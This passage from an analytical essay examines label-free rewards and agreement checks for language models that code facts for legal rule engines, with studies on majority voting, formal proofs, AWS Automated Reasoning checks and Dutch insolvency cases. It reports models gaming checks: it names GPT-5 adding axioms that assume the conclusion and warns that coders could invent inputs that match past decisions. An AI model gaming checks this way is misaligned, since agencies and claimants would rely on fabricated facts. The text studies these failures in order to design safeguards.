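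A coder could fail in the same way, and its output might look less odd because zero is a valid amount for earnings and a valid number of days. Checking declared types would not catch the error, and the engine would refuse every claim. The coder would also pass every paraphrase and irrelevant-edit check, as would any coder that ignores the narrative. A program could compare each field with the figure the model reaches in its reasoning, which would have exposed the sucrose answer. But if that comparison became part of the reward, the model might learn to write reasoning that ends in 0.

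In the same experiments, a small model with extra mathematical training improved under majority-vote reward, while the other models failed. Rahman and colleagues also found that Llama-3.2-3B, which had failed, could learn from majority votes after training on worked examples with full reasoning. More training on mathematical text beforehand increased the gain. A model that already codes facts fairly well may therefore improve under this reward while a weaker one would get worse, but telling which kind one has requires some labels.

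### When wrong votes cancel out

The argument so far treats each question separately, but training combines the adjustments from a whole batch of questions into one update. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (Wilson, Huang and Huang, 2026) uses this to explain why majority-vote rewards often work well. It reports that a question's own adjustment accounted for less than 1% of the measured change in the model's output on that question. A wrong label therefore does little damage unless many wrong labels push the model in the same direction.

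They tested this by comparing the update from each reward with the update from correct answers. A score of 1 means the two updates point in the same direction, 0 means they are unrelated, and a negative score means they point in opposing directions. The scores are estimates, so they can come out slightly above 1.

| Reward | Responses scored wrongly | Direction score |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 7.5% | 0.997 |
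| Correct labels, with random errors added | 20.4% | 1.011 |
| Correct labels, with errors added by a shared rule | 20.4% | 0.287 |
| The same, with more errors | 31.4% | −0.129 |

The random errors slowed learning but did not change its direction. The shared rule, which reversed the scores of the longest correct responses and the shortest incorrect ones, did far more harm at the same error rate. The majority vote's errors behaved like the random ones. In one batch, the most common answer was wrong on 76 questions, yet the update from the whole batch made the right answer more likely on 82% of them.

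This is good evidence that a wrong majority on one question can become right during training, but weaker evidence that majority votes can replace labels over a whole training run. After 20 steps, the accuracy of a 64-answer vote on a maths test had risen from 74.7% to 77.2% when the reward was based on majority votes, and to 84.5% when it was based on correct answers. Wilson and colleagues trained only one model, and 20 steps is far fewer than the 500 or so after which the science model collapsed. They also found that errors from successive steps built up slightly faster than independent errors would.

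For legal coding, it matters most whether the errors have a common cause. A slip in adding up one claimant's wages should behave like a random error. A model that treats "earnings" as salary alone makes the same mistake in every claim with a bonus, and a larger batch only adds more such claims. Wilson and colleagues expect self-generated labels to fail where misconceptions are widely shared. Their shared rule concerned the length of the response, so 0.287 does not estimate the damage from a misread statute. But an agency's training cases would all use the same statute and the same few inputs, which gives shared errors more chances to add up than a varied set of maths problems does.

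### How an early lead becomes permanent

When two answers start out nearly level, luck in the first few votes can decide which one the model ends up giving. Hwang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *The Race Is Decided Early!*, worked out the odds. In their simplest model, the probability that the second most likely answer wins is approximately

$$\Phi\left(-\frac{g}{\bar\sigma\sqrt{\eta}}\right),$$

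where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, *g* is the initial gap between the two answers in log-odds, η is the size of a training step and $\bar\sigma$ measures the noise in the votes. Larger steps give luck more influence. In one simulation with ten options and eight votes per step, the runner-up won 30% of the time. In a real network an update for one answer also affects the others, so the formula needs a correction, which can favour the runner-up.

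The team then trained three models on multiple-choice questions and counted a question as decided when one answer reached a probability of 95%. In the question sets they kept training on for 300 steps, no other answer overtook the winner on any of the 1,792 decided questions. *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning with Majority Voting* (2026) concerns an earlier stage, when the model still gives the right answer, but only in a minority of its responses. According to Hwang and colleagues, a wrong majority is almost irreversible after this stage.

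Suppose a coder enters 200 days for Mara in 52% of runs and 178 in the other 48%. Two training runs from this model could produce one coder that always enters 200 and another that always enters 178. Before training, a reviewer could tell from the split that the meaning of "lived with" was in doubt, but neither trained coder's answers would show a split. An agency should therefore save the original model's answers and have a lawyer settle the close splits before training starts.

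This result is compatible with the one from *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*. In the batch experiments, updates from other questions could turn a wrong majority into a right one early in training, whereas for each of the 1,792 questions, the model had already put nearly all the probability on a single answer. Stopping early would keep more of the uncertainty, but agreement alone isn't enough to tell when to stop.

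### Adding an outside test to the vote

Majority voting takes little compute, so several remedies keep it and add a requirement that the model can't meet just by agreeing with itself. *JURY-RL* (Chen, Fu and colleagues, 2026) adds a formal proof. The model answers a maths problem eight times, and a system translates the problem and the most common answer into the formal language Lean and tries to prove that the answer is correct. If the proof succeeds, the responses with that answer earn the reward. If it fails, those responses get a small penalty, and the others get rewards or penalties according to how common their answers are among the remaining responses.

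*Co-rewarding* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) turns a paraphrase check into a reward. The model answers a question and a reworded version of it several times each, and the most common answer to one version serves as the label for the other. In a second variant, a slowly updated copy of the model supplies the labels.

Chen and colleagues compared these methods on three small models, with this table's scores averaged over nine tests of mathematics, coding and general ability.

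| Model | Majority vote | Co-rewarding | JURY-RL | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 32.6 | 34.7 | 35.4 | 35.6 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 30.9 | 30.5 | 31.9 | 31.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 41.4 | 41.3 | 43.9 | 43.9 |

JURY-RL performed about as well as training on correct answers. Co-rewarding beat majority voting on only one of the three models tested here, although its developers report an average gain of 3.31% over other self-rewarding methods on maths tests.

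JURY-RL's advantage over majority voting is only 0.9 to 2.8 points, and another result from Chen and colleagues is a reason to be careful with differences of this size. They tested a variant that still rewards the majority answer when the proof fails. By their own formula, the majority then earns 1 whether or not there is a proof, which is plain majority voting. Yet the variant scored 28.3 on the first model, where majority voting scored 32.6, and 34.2 on the third, where majority voting scored 41.4. Chen and colleagues interpret the gap as evidence that rewarding an unproved majority speeds up collapse, but the two rewards are the same, so the gap must come from chance or from some difference in the set-up.

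The proof also doesn't guarantee that an answer is right. About 15.5% of the answers that passed the Lean test during training were wrong. Chen and colleagues trace these errors to steps before the proof, such as translating the problem into Lean, and not to the prover. A rule engine has the same weakness, because a prover could test whether 15,700 is right for Mara's claim only if it had a formal version of her narrative, and producing that version is the coding task itself.

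Two other remedies use more than the answer that wins the vote. Zhang, Yao and colleagues reward responses whose intermediate steps already point towards the final answer. With this reward, Llama-3.2-3B scored 51.2% on a maths test, compared with 51.8% when trained on correct answers. A coder that takes "earnings" to mean salary would probably reason steadily towards 14,200, so this reward might favour its mistake. Yang and colleagues give less weight to questions where the model's answers nearly all agree, and also use a better way of weighing votes. Qwen2.5-7B's average over three maths tests rose from 51.6% to 53.8%, compared with 78.7% for training on correct answers.

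### Extra axioms and mistranslated premises

A model can also pass a formal check by changing the check's input. This is a form of gaming, which means passing a check in a way that does not make the coding correct, intentionally or not. Kim, Poiroux and Bosselut (2026) looked for gaming in 303 logic problems in *Do LLMs Game Formalization?*. GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 had to translate English premises into Lean axioms, which a proof may assume, and then prove or disprove a conclusion. Lean can verify the proof but not whether the axioms match the English.

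In the first set-up, each model did everything in one pass. Sometimes it could choose its answer freely. Sometimes it had to prove a given answer or report failure, and in one version the prompt hinted that a literal translation might not be enough. The models mostly reported failure instead of forcing a proof. Of the 124 wrong answers the team classified, 95 used faithful translations. The unfaithful share was about 35% with the hint and 16% without it, but these percentages represent only 17 and 12 cases.

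Kim and colleagues ran each problem twice, once with "true" as the required answer and once with "false". This helped test whether the translations were faithful, because a faithful translation can support at most one of these answers unless the premises contradict each other. On the larger set of 203 problems, both proofs succeeded on 7 to 11 problems per model and condition, and at most four remained after the team removed faulty problems. They found no systematic gaming in this set-up, but they caution that some unfaithful translations may have escaped their tests.

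In the second set-up, the model first wrote the axioms and then, in a separate step, had to find a proof without changing them. GPT-5 added axioms in 107 of 909 runs, and more than half of the additions assumed the conclusion. Comparing the two stages revealed the additions immediately. They were more common after failed attempts, so if a coding agent reruns an engine after an error message, its second and third codings deserve closer review than its first.

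DeepSeek-R1 changed its locked axioms in only two runs, but it gave 111 wrong definite answers in this set-up, and its errors were in the original translation, where comparing the stages could not reveal them. One problem had a premise that the United States had won the most medals in Tokyo and a conclusion about the last summer Olympics. It did not include the fact that those Games took place in Tokyo. GPT-5 translated the premise faithfully, could not prove the conclusion, added it as an axiom, and still reported the answer as uncertain. DeepSeek-R1 translated the premise as if it already stated the conclusion, and wrote in its reasoning that this would make the proof trivial. Its answer, "true", was correct, so anyone checking only the answer would have accepted it. The model that the team used as a judge also missed the mistranslation.

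The researchers prompted these models but did not train them against the check. They found no systematic gaming in one pass, but this is little evidence of what a model would do after thousands of rewards for successful proofs. Training would make even a rare mistranslation more common if it was rewarded.

### Right results from wrong facts

Rewarding a coder based only on the rule engine's result could encourage the same kind of mistake. Suppose an agency has past decisions on file but no record of the correct inputs, and it rewards a coder whenever the engine's result matches the past decision. Mara's claim was refused, so these codings would earn the following rewards, assuming that a temporary absence does not end residence.

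| Days with relative | Hours of care | Earnings | Result | Reward | Coding correct? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 21 | 15,700 | refused | 1 | yes |
| 178 | 21 | 14,200 | refused | 1 | no |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | refused | 1 | no |
| 200 | 21 | 14,200 | granted | 0 | no |

The supplement has three tests, and a claimant can pass or fail each one, so there are eight possible patterns of results. One leads to a grant and the other seven to a refusal. The coder therefore can't tell from a refusal on file which tests Mara failed. With 12 such tests, 4,095 patterns would lead to a refusal.

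A model could earn a high reward by guessing the decision from the general impression of a narrative, then entering zeros for claims that seem weak and a stock set of passing values for claims that seem strong. The engine would still apply the statute perfectly, but the model would in effect be making the decision, and the recorded inputs would be invented. This would be harder if the engine calculated a tax amount, because the model's inputs would have to produce the exact figure. It would be easier if there were no decisions on file and the reward depended on a majority vote over the engine's results, because a model that made every claim fail would always match the majority.

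Must-change edits can close much of this gap. If the agency deletes Mara's bonus from the narrative, the engine should grant the supplement. A coder that entered 178 days and earnings of 14,200 for the original would probably enter them again, and the claim would still fail. To earn the reward on both versions, the coder has to enter facts that pass all three tests without the bonus and fail at least one with it. The exact values could still be wrong, because 190 days passes the same test as 200.

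Applying these results to coding facts for a legal rule engine is an extrapolation, because the training runs described here used other subjects, such as mathematics, science and multiple-choice general knowledge. Co-rewarding tested invariance as a reward, but none of the runs rewarded a model for citing supporting passages or for translating a text faithfully. JURY-RL comes closest to rewarding faithful translation, but a separate system translates the model's answer, and the reward is for the answer.

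A citation reward could easily favour the wrong value for Mara. If the judge looks at only one passage at a time, a coder would get a higher reward by leaving out the bonus. A false alarm only wastes a reviewer's time when the model is fixed, but during training it teaches the model to avoid the correct answer.

### Protecting a check from training

The simplest protection is to leave at least one check out of the reward and use it only for measurement. This check should differ in kind from the checks in the reward. After training on agreement, for example, a must-change edit would expose a coder that always enters 0, while a paraphrase check would not. Rahman and colleagues recommend watching for a training reward that has levelled off while performance on separate tests stays flat. The held-out check also becomes less informative with repeated use. If an agency trains 20 coders and keeps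 the one with the best score on that check, it has selected for passing the check, even though the score was never part of the reward.

Using separate models for coding and checking helps when the two make different mistakes, but it does not guarantee a good reward. In the JURY-RL experiments, using another language model as a judge gave average scores of 34.0, 30.9 and 41.6 on the three models, barely different from majority voting on the last two. About 24% of the answers that the judge accepted were wrong. If the judge stays the same while the coder trains, any type of error that the judge regularly accepts can become more common. The two-stage logic experiment suggests a simple precaution: save each coding before the engine runs and compare it with any later version. This would reveal an added fact, but not a misreading in the first coding.

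Must-change edits seem the most promising label-free addition to the reward, because a coder that ignores the narrative would lose reward. Varying the edits matters even more here than in ordinary testing, because a training run would repeat them thousands of times. The edits also cannot show which convention is correct, so a coder that always treats a residential course as a break in residence could still earn the full reward.

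The agency still needs labelled cases to catch the errors that training is most likely to entrench. A small audit can detect a large decline in accuracy. Suppose a coder starts with 10% of its codings wrong, and the agency stops training if it finds more than 15 errors in 100 labelled cases. This rule stops training about 87% of the time if the error rate has doubled to 20%, and about 4% of the time if it hasn't changed. The agency has to keep the 100 cases out of the reward, and if it uses them to choose the final coder, it needs a fresh sample to test that coder.

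A random sample may include few cases that depend on a given contested term, such as "lived with" or "earnings", so the agency should also label some cases for each of these terms. The labels need not be perfect. When Rahman and colleagues replaced up to 30% of the correct answers with the model's own most common wrong answer, test performance in most settings stayed close to what training on clean labels achieved. But if the agency's past decisions all left bonuses out of earnings, the labels would contain that error in every such case, and the audit would mark the coder's identical mistake as correct.

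## Evidence from a commercial service and from Dutch insolvency cases

Most of the results so far come from experiments, but businesses have been able to buy an agreement check since August 2025. Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing division, sells it under the name Automated Reasoning checks. AWS put its main claim in the title of the launch post, *Minimize AI hallucinations and deliver up to 99% verification accuracy* (2025).

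The service is meant to catch chatbots' wrong answers about rules such as refund terms or leave entitlements. A business uploads a document containing its rules, and language models turn it into a policy consisting of logical rules and a list of typed variables with descriptions. Whenever the chatbot answers a question, several models independently translate the question and answer into values for those variables. A solver then tests whether the answer follows from the rules. The facts mostly come from the question, so translating the question is much like coding a narrative for a rule engine, except that the text is a few sentences long instead of several pages.

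The confidence score of a translation is the share of models that produced an equivalent one. If the score is below a threshold that the business sets, the service reports the translation as ambiguous instead of relying on it.

### Parental leave with three translators

The example in AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks concepts* is a rule that gives parental leave to full-time employees with more than 12 months of service. An employee says that she works full time and has been there for 18 months, and the chatbot tells her that she is eligible. The models should produce this:

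```
isFullTime = true
tenureMonths = 18
claim: eligibleForParentalLeave = true
```

The claim follows from the rule, so the result is "valid".

Suppose she says "2 years" instead. If the variable is described only as "How long the employee has worked", a model may enter 2 instead of 24. If two of three models enter 24 and the third enters 2, the translations score 2/3 and 1/3. At the default threshold, which requires all three to agree, the service reports an ambiguity and shows both translations. If all three models enter 2, the score is 1.0 and the service gives no warning. The solver then can't confirm that she is eligible, although she is.

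The service compares the translations as well as the solver's verdicts. This matters because reversing a "greater than" sign can change what a formula means without changing the verdict, as *Beyond Solver Verdicts* (2026) points out. Comparing translations would also flag the two codings that led to the same refusal of Mara's claim for different reasons.

However, the published algorithm counts one translation as support for another if the first logically implies the second. Suppose an employee mentions only her two years of service. Two models record 24 months, and the third also assumes that she works full time. If everyone with 24 months of service is eligible, then full-time employees with 24 months are eligible too, so the translation with the invented fact scores 3/3 and the faithful one only 2/3. The service would still report an ambiguity at the default threshold, but a developer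 who chose the higher-scoring translation would choose the wrong one.

### What the 99% measures

An, Bayless and colleagues, in *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification*, report the tests behind the claim. They aim for a soundness of at least 99%, which they define as

$$\text{soundness} = 1 - \frac{\text{wrong statements confirmed as valid}}{\text{all statements checked}}.$$

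The denominator includes every statement that the service declined to confirm, so a checker that never confirmed anything would score 100%.

The test set comes from ConditionalQA, a collection of questions about documents, with human-written answers. An and colleagues used the development portion, which covers 59 documents. They made wrong answers by removing conditions, reversing claims or merging contradictory conditions. The resulting set has 377 valid and 186 invalid examples. They ran each example three times, for 1,689 decisions. The last column below follows from their counts.

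| Translations that must agree | Valid statements confirmed | Wrong statements confirmed | Soundness | Confirmed statements that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One translation, no comparison | 317 of 1,131 (28.0%) | 27 of 558 | 98.4% | 7.8% |
| Two of three | 191 of 1,131 (16.9%) | 14 of 558 | 99.2% | 6.8% |
| All three | 169 of 1,131 (14.9%) | 10 of 558 | 99.4% | 5.6% |

At the strictest threshold, the service confirmed about one valid statement in seven, and about one in eighteen of its confirmations was wrong. Requiring agreement removed 17 of the 27 wrong confirmations, but also 148 of the 317 correct ones.

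Much of the gain in soundness comes from confirming less. Discarding the same share of the single-translation confirmations at random would have left about 14 wrong ones and raised soundness to 99.2%, already above the target. The share of confirmations that were wrong fell from 7.8% to 5.6%, but with so few errors the difference could easily be due to chance.

An and colleagues defend their measure by saying that a company with thousands of conversations a day wants to know how often any given customer will receive a wrong approval. An unconfirmed answer can go back to the chatbot or on to a person. Their measure is reasonable for a chatbot, but an agency that acts on accepted codings needs to know how many of those are wrong, so the last column is more useful to it. The agency might also prefer a different trade-off. For example, a single judge model, Claude Sonnet 4.5 with extended thinking,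 read the documents directly and confirmed 55.0% of the valid statements, and 7.3% of its confirmations were wrong.

Amazon built the service and ran the tests, and nearly all the researchers work for AWS. Their extended version of ConditionalQA is not public, so outsiders can't repeat the comparison exactly. The wrong answers were made by mechanical alteration, and An and colleagues acknowledge that they may not resemble the mistakes models make in practice. Models had written the policies from the documents and nobody had corrected them, so a wrong confirmation could come from a bad rule as well as from a badly translated fact. The 5.6% figure is therefore not an estimate of the share of wrong codings.

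A smaller test on an airline's refund policy suggests that the rules matter a lot. After people spent several hours correcting the policy, the service confirmed 20 of 44 valid statements, up from 11, and none of 18 wrong ones, down from two. With only 20 confirmations, all correct, the true share of wrong confirmations could still be as high as 14%. People had also used most of the test statements while making the corrections.

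The service gives the chatbot feedback on rejected answers so that it can rewrite them. On policies from six businesses, three rounds of rewriting raised the share of valid answers from 9% to 46%. Repeated attempts also give a wrong answer more chances to pass. In a similar test on the ConditionalQA questions, ten rounds raised the number of confirmed answers from 55 to 123, but a panel of three judge models rejected about 43% of the 123. Those rejections may reflect the panel's errors more than faults in the answers, since the panel had also failed to confirm about two-thirds of the valid statements in the main benchmark.

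### Facts with no variable

Models can agree completely and still leave out something important, because they can record only what the variables allow. AWS gives the example of a student who claims they can hand in homework late because of "a fake doctor's note". If the policy has a variable for a doctor's note but none for whether the note is genuine, the service may confirm the claim as valid. Adding more models would not help, because they would all use the same variables.

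As a partial safeguard, the service also returns text that the models identified as relevant but could not translate. AWS expects the fake note to appear there and tells developers to treat such text as a warning, but a program that looks only for the word "valid" would miss it.

The supplement's engine has the same gap. If Mara wrote that her cousin had signed her employer's earnings statement, every model could correctly enter the amount on the statement, and no field would record the forgery. An agency could list uncited sentences as well as uncited amounts and dates, but that would add many false alarms. Letting the models leave out sentences they consider irrelevant would shorten the list, but they might also leave out the one about the cousin. When a reviewer finds such a fact, the agency can add a field for it so that later codings can record it.

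### A Dutch insolvency rule in Catala

The service's examples mostly involve facts such as length of employment. In *Machina Pauliana*, Boven, Behnke and Graus (2026) tested a rule with much harder inputs. Under Dutch law, the person who manages a bankrupt estate can undo certain earlier transactions that harmed the creditors. For example, a director might sell the company car to himself a few months before the bankruptcy and set the price against a loan he claims to have made to the company. He would recover his money in full at the expense of the other creditors.

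Boven and colleagues wrote the rule by hand in Catala, with help from an insolvency practitioner and a legal scholar. Language models read the facts and the dispute and supply 15 inputs: two dates and 13 yes/no findings. Eight of the findings concern what the debtor and the other party knew, or should have known, about the harm to creditors, and when the law presumes that knowledge. Applying the open-textured terms depends heavily on judgment and case law, so for these the models can also use passages from a collection of 846 earlier court decisions.

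The Dutch insolvency study tested Gemini 3.5 Flash, GPT-5.5 and Mistral Medium 3.5 on ten court cases, mostly from a journal that selects legally interesting ones. GPT-5.5 got seven verdicts right and Mistral six, regardless of how many earlier judgments they were given. Gemini got seven right when given no earlier judgments or five, and six when given ten. Seven out of ten is compatible with a true accuracy from about 35% to 93%. F1 scores were 0.82 to 0.89 on whether the transaction was voluntary, 0.75 to 0.86 on whether it harmed creditors, and only 0.10 to 0.25 on the knowledge requirement.

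The published scores are consistent with yes being the right answer for only five knowledge inputs across all ten cases. If that total is right, GPT-5.5 correctly answered yes for three of the five but also wrongly answered yes 16 to 18 times. It still got seven verdicts right, so many of these mistakes probably didn't affect the verdict. For instance, a wrong finding about knowledge has no effect if the claim fails on another requirement.

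Giving the models more judgments did not clearly improve their scores. In one case, GPT-5.5 correctly found that a payment was voluntary and cited a 2006 judgment in support, but it had made the same finding without any judgments. The citation still makes the finding easier for a lawyer to check.

### Three models agree on a wrong finding

In one case (JOR 2014/78), all three models coded the debtor's knowledge as unproven when given five earlier judgments. The engine therefore returned the wrong result, that the transaction could stand. The court had treated knowledge as established because it was insufficiently disputed. Boven and colleagues say this was hard to infer from the text the models received.

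An agreement check would have accepted this finding even at the strictest threshold. Models from different companies often share errors, but here the text itself is a likely cause, so a fourth model would probably have been wrong too. Keeping "unknown" separate from "no", as Handschuh and colleagues do, would be a better remedy because the engine could then prompt a person to check the court file.

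Mistral's explanation in the same case contained another error. The law presumes knowledge for certain transactions in the year before a bankruptcy, but the explanation applied this presumption to a transaction from 2005, when the bankruptcy was in 2009. The engine calculated that the two dates were more than a year apart and correctly rejected the presumption. The explanation remained unchanged, however, so it would give readers a false account of how the engine reached its result.

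This is a good reason to give an engine dates instead of a model's conclusions about them. If the engine had used Mistral's yes-or-no answer on whether the transaction fell within the year, that answer would probably have been an incorrect yes. The engine might then have reached the court's verdict for a reason the court never gave.

### Disagreement from errors and from open questions

In another case, JOR 2026/137, GPT-5.5 and Gemini cited the same earlier judgment but gave different answers on whether passing a payment on to a third party had harmed the creditors. Gemini applied the judgment by analogy and found harm because the money was no longer available to the creditors. GPT-5.5 distinguished the judgment because it treated the payment as correcting a bank's mistake, and it found no harm. The court agreed with GPT-5.5, but Boven and colleagues consider both positions defensible.

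An agreement check would rightly have flagged this finding, even though neither model had misread the facts. Faults in the list of variables can also cause flags, because they can make models disagree even when the text is perfectly clear. AWS's *Troubleshoot and refine your Automated Reasoning policy* lists several such faults, including two variables for the same thing, a missing unit, and a percentage that one model writes as 5 and another as 0.05.

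*Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (Nakamura, Tan and Yean, 2026) provides broader evidence that disagreement often comes from the text or the instructions. The researchers took yes/no coding tasks from 14 political science studies, with 100 texts each, and gave the same instructions to 13 models and three human coders. The models disagreed with one another more on texts that also divided the human coders. Clarifying one vague set of instructions increased agreement both among the human coders and between them and the models. The human coders were the three researchers, and the tasks were not legal. The study also does not show that texts are easy or correctly coded whenever all the models agree, and JOR 2014/78 illustrates that they may not be.

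A reviewer can find the cause of a disagreement by comparing the facts behind the two values. If one model has Mara moving in on 15 June and another on 15 July, one of them has misread the narrative, and rereading it will show which. If both have the same move-in date, the same course and the same weekends at home, but one enters 200 days and the other 178, they have applied different meanings of "lived with", which rereading the narrative won't resolve. This comparison is much easier if the coding records the dates as well as the total.

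| Example | Do the models agree? | Likely cause | Sensible response |
|---|---|---|---|
| "2 years" becomes 2 or 24 | no | the description gives no unit | correct the description and code again |
| "Can they take leave?" | no | the text does not identify the person | ask whoever wrote it |
| Mara moved in on 15 June or 15 July | no | one model misread the date | reread the narrative |
| Harm to creditors in JOR 2026/137 | no | the law allows more than one argument | have a lawyer decide |
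| Knowledge in JOR 2014/78 | yes | the text does not show why the court accepted the point | enter "unknown" and check the file |
| A fake doctor's note | yes | no variable records that it is fake | read the untranslated text |

When a text can be read in two ways, an example where the readings give different answers can help a person choose between them. Hall and Eiers use a solver to find such examples for ambiguous software requirements, and Amazon's service returns similar scenarios with its ambiguous results. In Mara's case, the agency could ask a lawyer whether someone who moves in on 15 June and is away on a course in September, except at weekends, has lived there for 200 days or 178.

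Automating this step is riskier. In June 2026 AWS added a tool that rewrites variable descriptions to reduce ambiguous translations (*Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails add new policy refinement workflows*, 2026). Telling models to convert years to months is a harmless way to make their translations agree. A new description of "lived with" that excludes weeks away on a course would also make them agree, but it would settle a legal question for every later claimant. The customer has to accept the changes before they take effect, so someone with legal knowledge should check for changes like this.

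### When abstention is right

*Challenges for Generative AI in Legal Reasoning* (2025) explains that legislators sometimes use words like "reasonable" or "fair" deliberately, so that courts can decide case by case. Until a court has decided, there may be no correct value for a model to find. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) makes a similar objection to judges who ask language models what a disputed word means, as the US judge Kevin Newsom did when he used ChatGPT to test the meaning of "landscaping". Even if the model were perfectly reliable, judges who ask it would be assuming that there is only one correct answer.

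Abstaining on every open-textured term would be excessive, though. *Closing the Loop* (2026) relates open texture to what the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart called the penumbra, the doubtful cases around a rule's settled core. Mara's September is in the penumbra, but someone who spent every night of 2025 at her father's house lived with him on any reading, so a model can safely enter 365 days.

Abstention therefore seems right when the facts are clear, the law allows more than one value, and the result depends on which value the engine uses. It is also right when the narrative lacks a fact that matters and the claimant can't supply it. It is a poor response to a missing unit, because correcting the description once helps every later case. Mara's claim doesn't have to wait for a ruling on September either, because her earnings are too high on any day count.

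The models may all make the same choice on a contested point, so it would be a mistake to abstain only when they disagree. An expert can mark the risky inputs in advance. *Beyond Imperfect Alternatives with Rulemapping* (2026) applies a method called Rulemapping to online hate speech. In this method, the expert who sets out the rule decides which elements a program can compute and which a language model must interpret. An agency could add a category of elements for a person to decide, with a trigger such as any absence of more than two weeks.

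Boven and colleagues note that routine claims to undo a transaction are settled out of court and leave no public record, so their ten Dutch cases are harder than average and don't show how often a system would have to abstain in ordinary work. They suggest testing the system with insolvency practitioners, who could correct its inputs and arguments as they go. A model that disagrees with the court may still have found a defensible argument for the losing side, which is useful to a lawyer preparing a case but not to a rule engine, which requires a value as input.

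### Checks on real applications for public money

Portugal has used a label-free check on a large scale. *Leveraging LLMs to Streamline the Review of Public Funding Applications* (Marques, Duarte and colleagues, 2025) describes a programme that reimburses people for making their homes more energy-efficient. The programme received about 80,000 applications, averaging eleven documents each. GPT-4o extracted values such as the invoice total and the buyer's name, and the system compared them with what the applicant had declared. It marked matching items as needing no verification and sent mismatches to a reviewer.

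This is an agreement check between the model and the applicant. They are unlikely to misread an invoice in the same way, so a match between them should be stronger evidence of a correct reading than a match between two models. But applicants have a reason to overstate their costs, and the check would not catch a false declaration backed by a matching forged invoice.

Marques and colleagues, who built the system, tested it on about 7,000 fields from 200 applications. They found 88% of its outputs accurate and estimated that reviewers could skip manual checks on about 76% of the fields. The 76% includes outputs that were obviously wrong, such as those with a misplaced digit. The team reported that cases where the system missed a real discrepancy were rare.

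Reviewers became about 20% more productive, and the share of applicants who appealed fell from 25.8% to 20.4%. False alarms took up time, and some reviewers lost confidence in the tool after seeing errors, most of which were minor or false alerts. These figures compare periods before and after the tool arrived, so other changes may explain part of the improvement.

A trial in Colorado shows that such comparisons can mislead. In *Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration*, Magesh, Martin and colleagues (2026) tested a system that helps staff investigate unemployment claims. It drafts follow-up questions for the claimant and the employer rather than coding facts. Asking such questions is one way to fill gaps that would otherwise force a coder to abstain. The system did substantially better than past practice, and staff rated it highly. But in a randomized trial on real past cases,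 it improved neither quality nor efficiency compared with staff working without it, although it may have made their work more consistent.

Unemployment insurance also has a review routine that would suit checking coded facts. Every quarter, federal and state quality teams review a random sample of eligibility decisions to see whether staff applied the law correctly and gave adequate reasons. If an agency used a language model to fill in a rule engine's inputs, the same teams could record the correct value of each input in their sample, including inputs that had passed every check.
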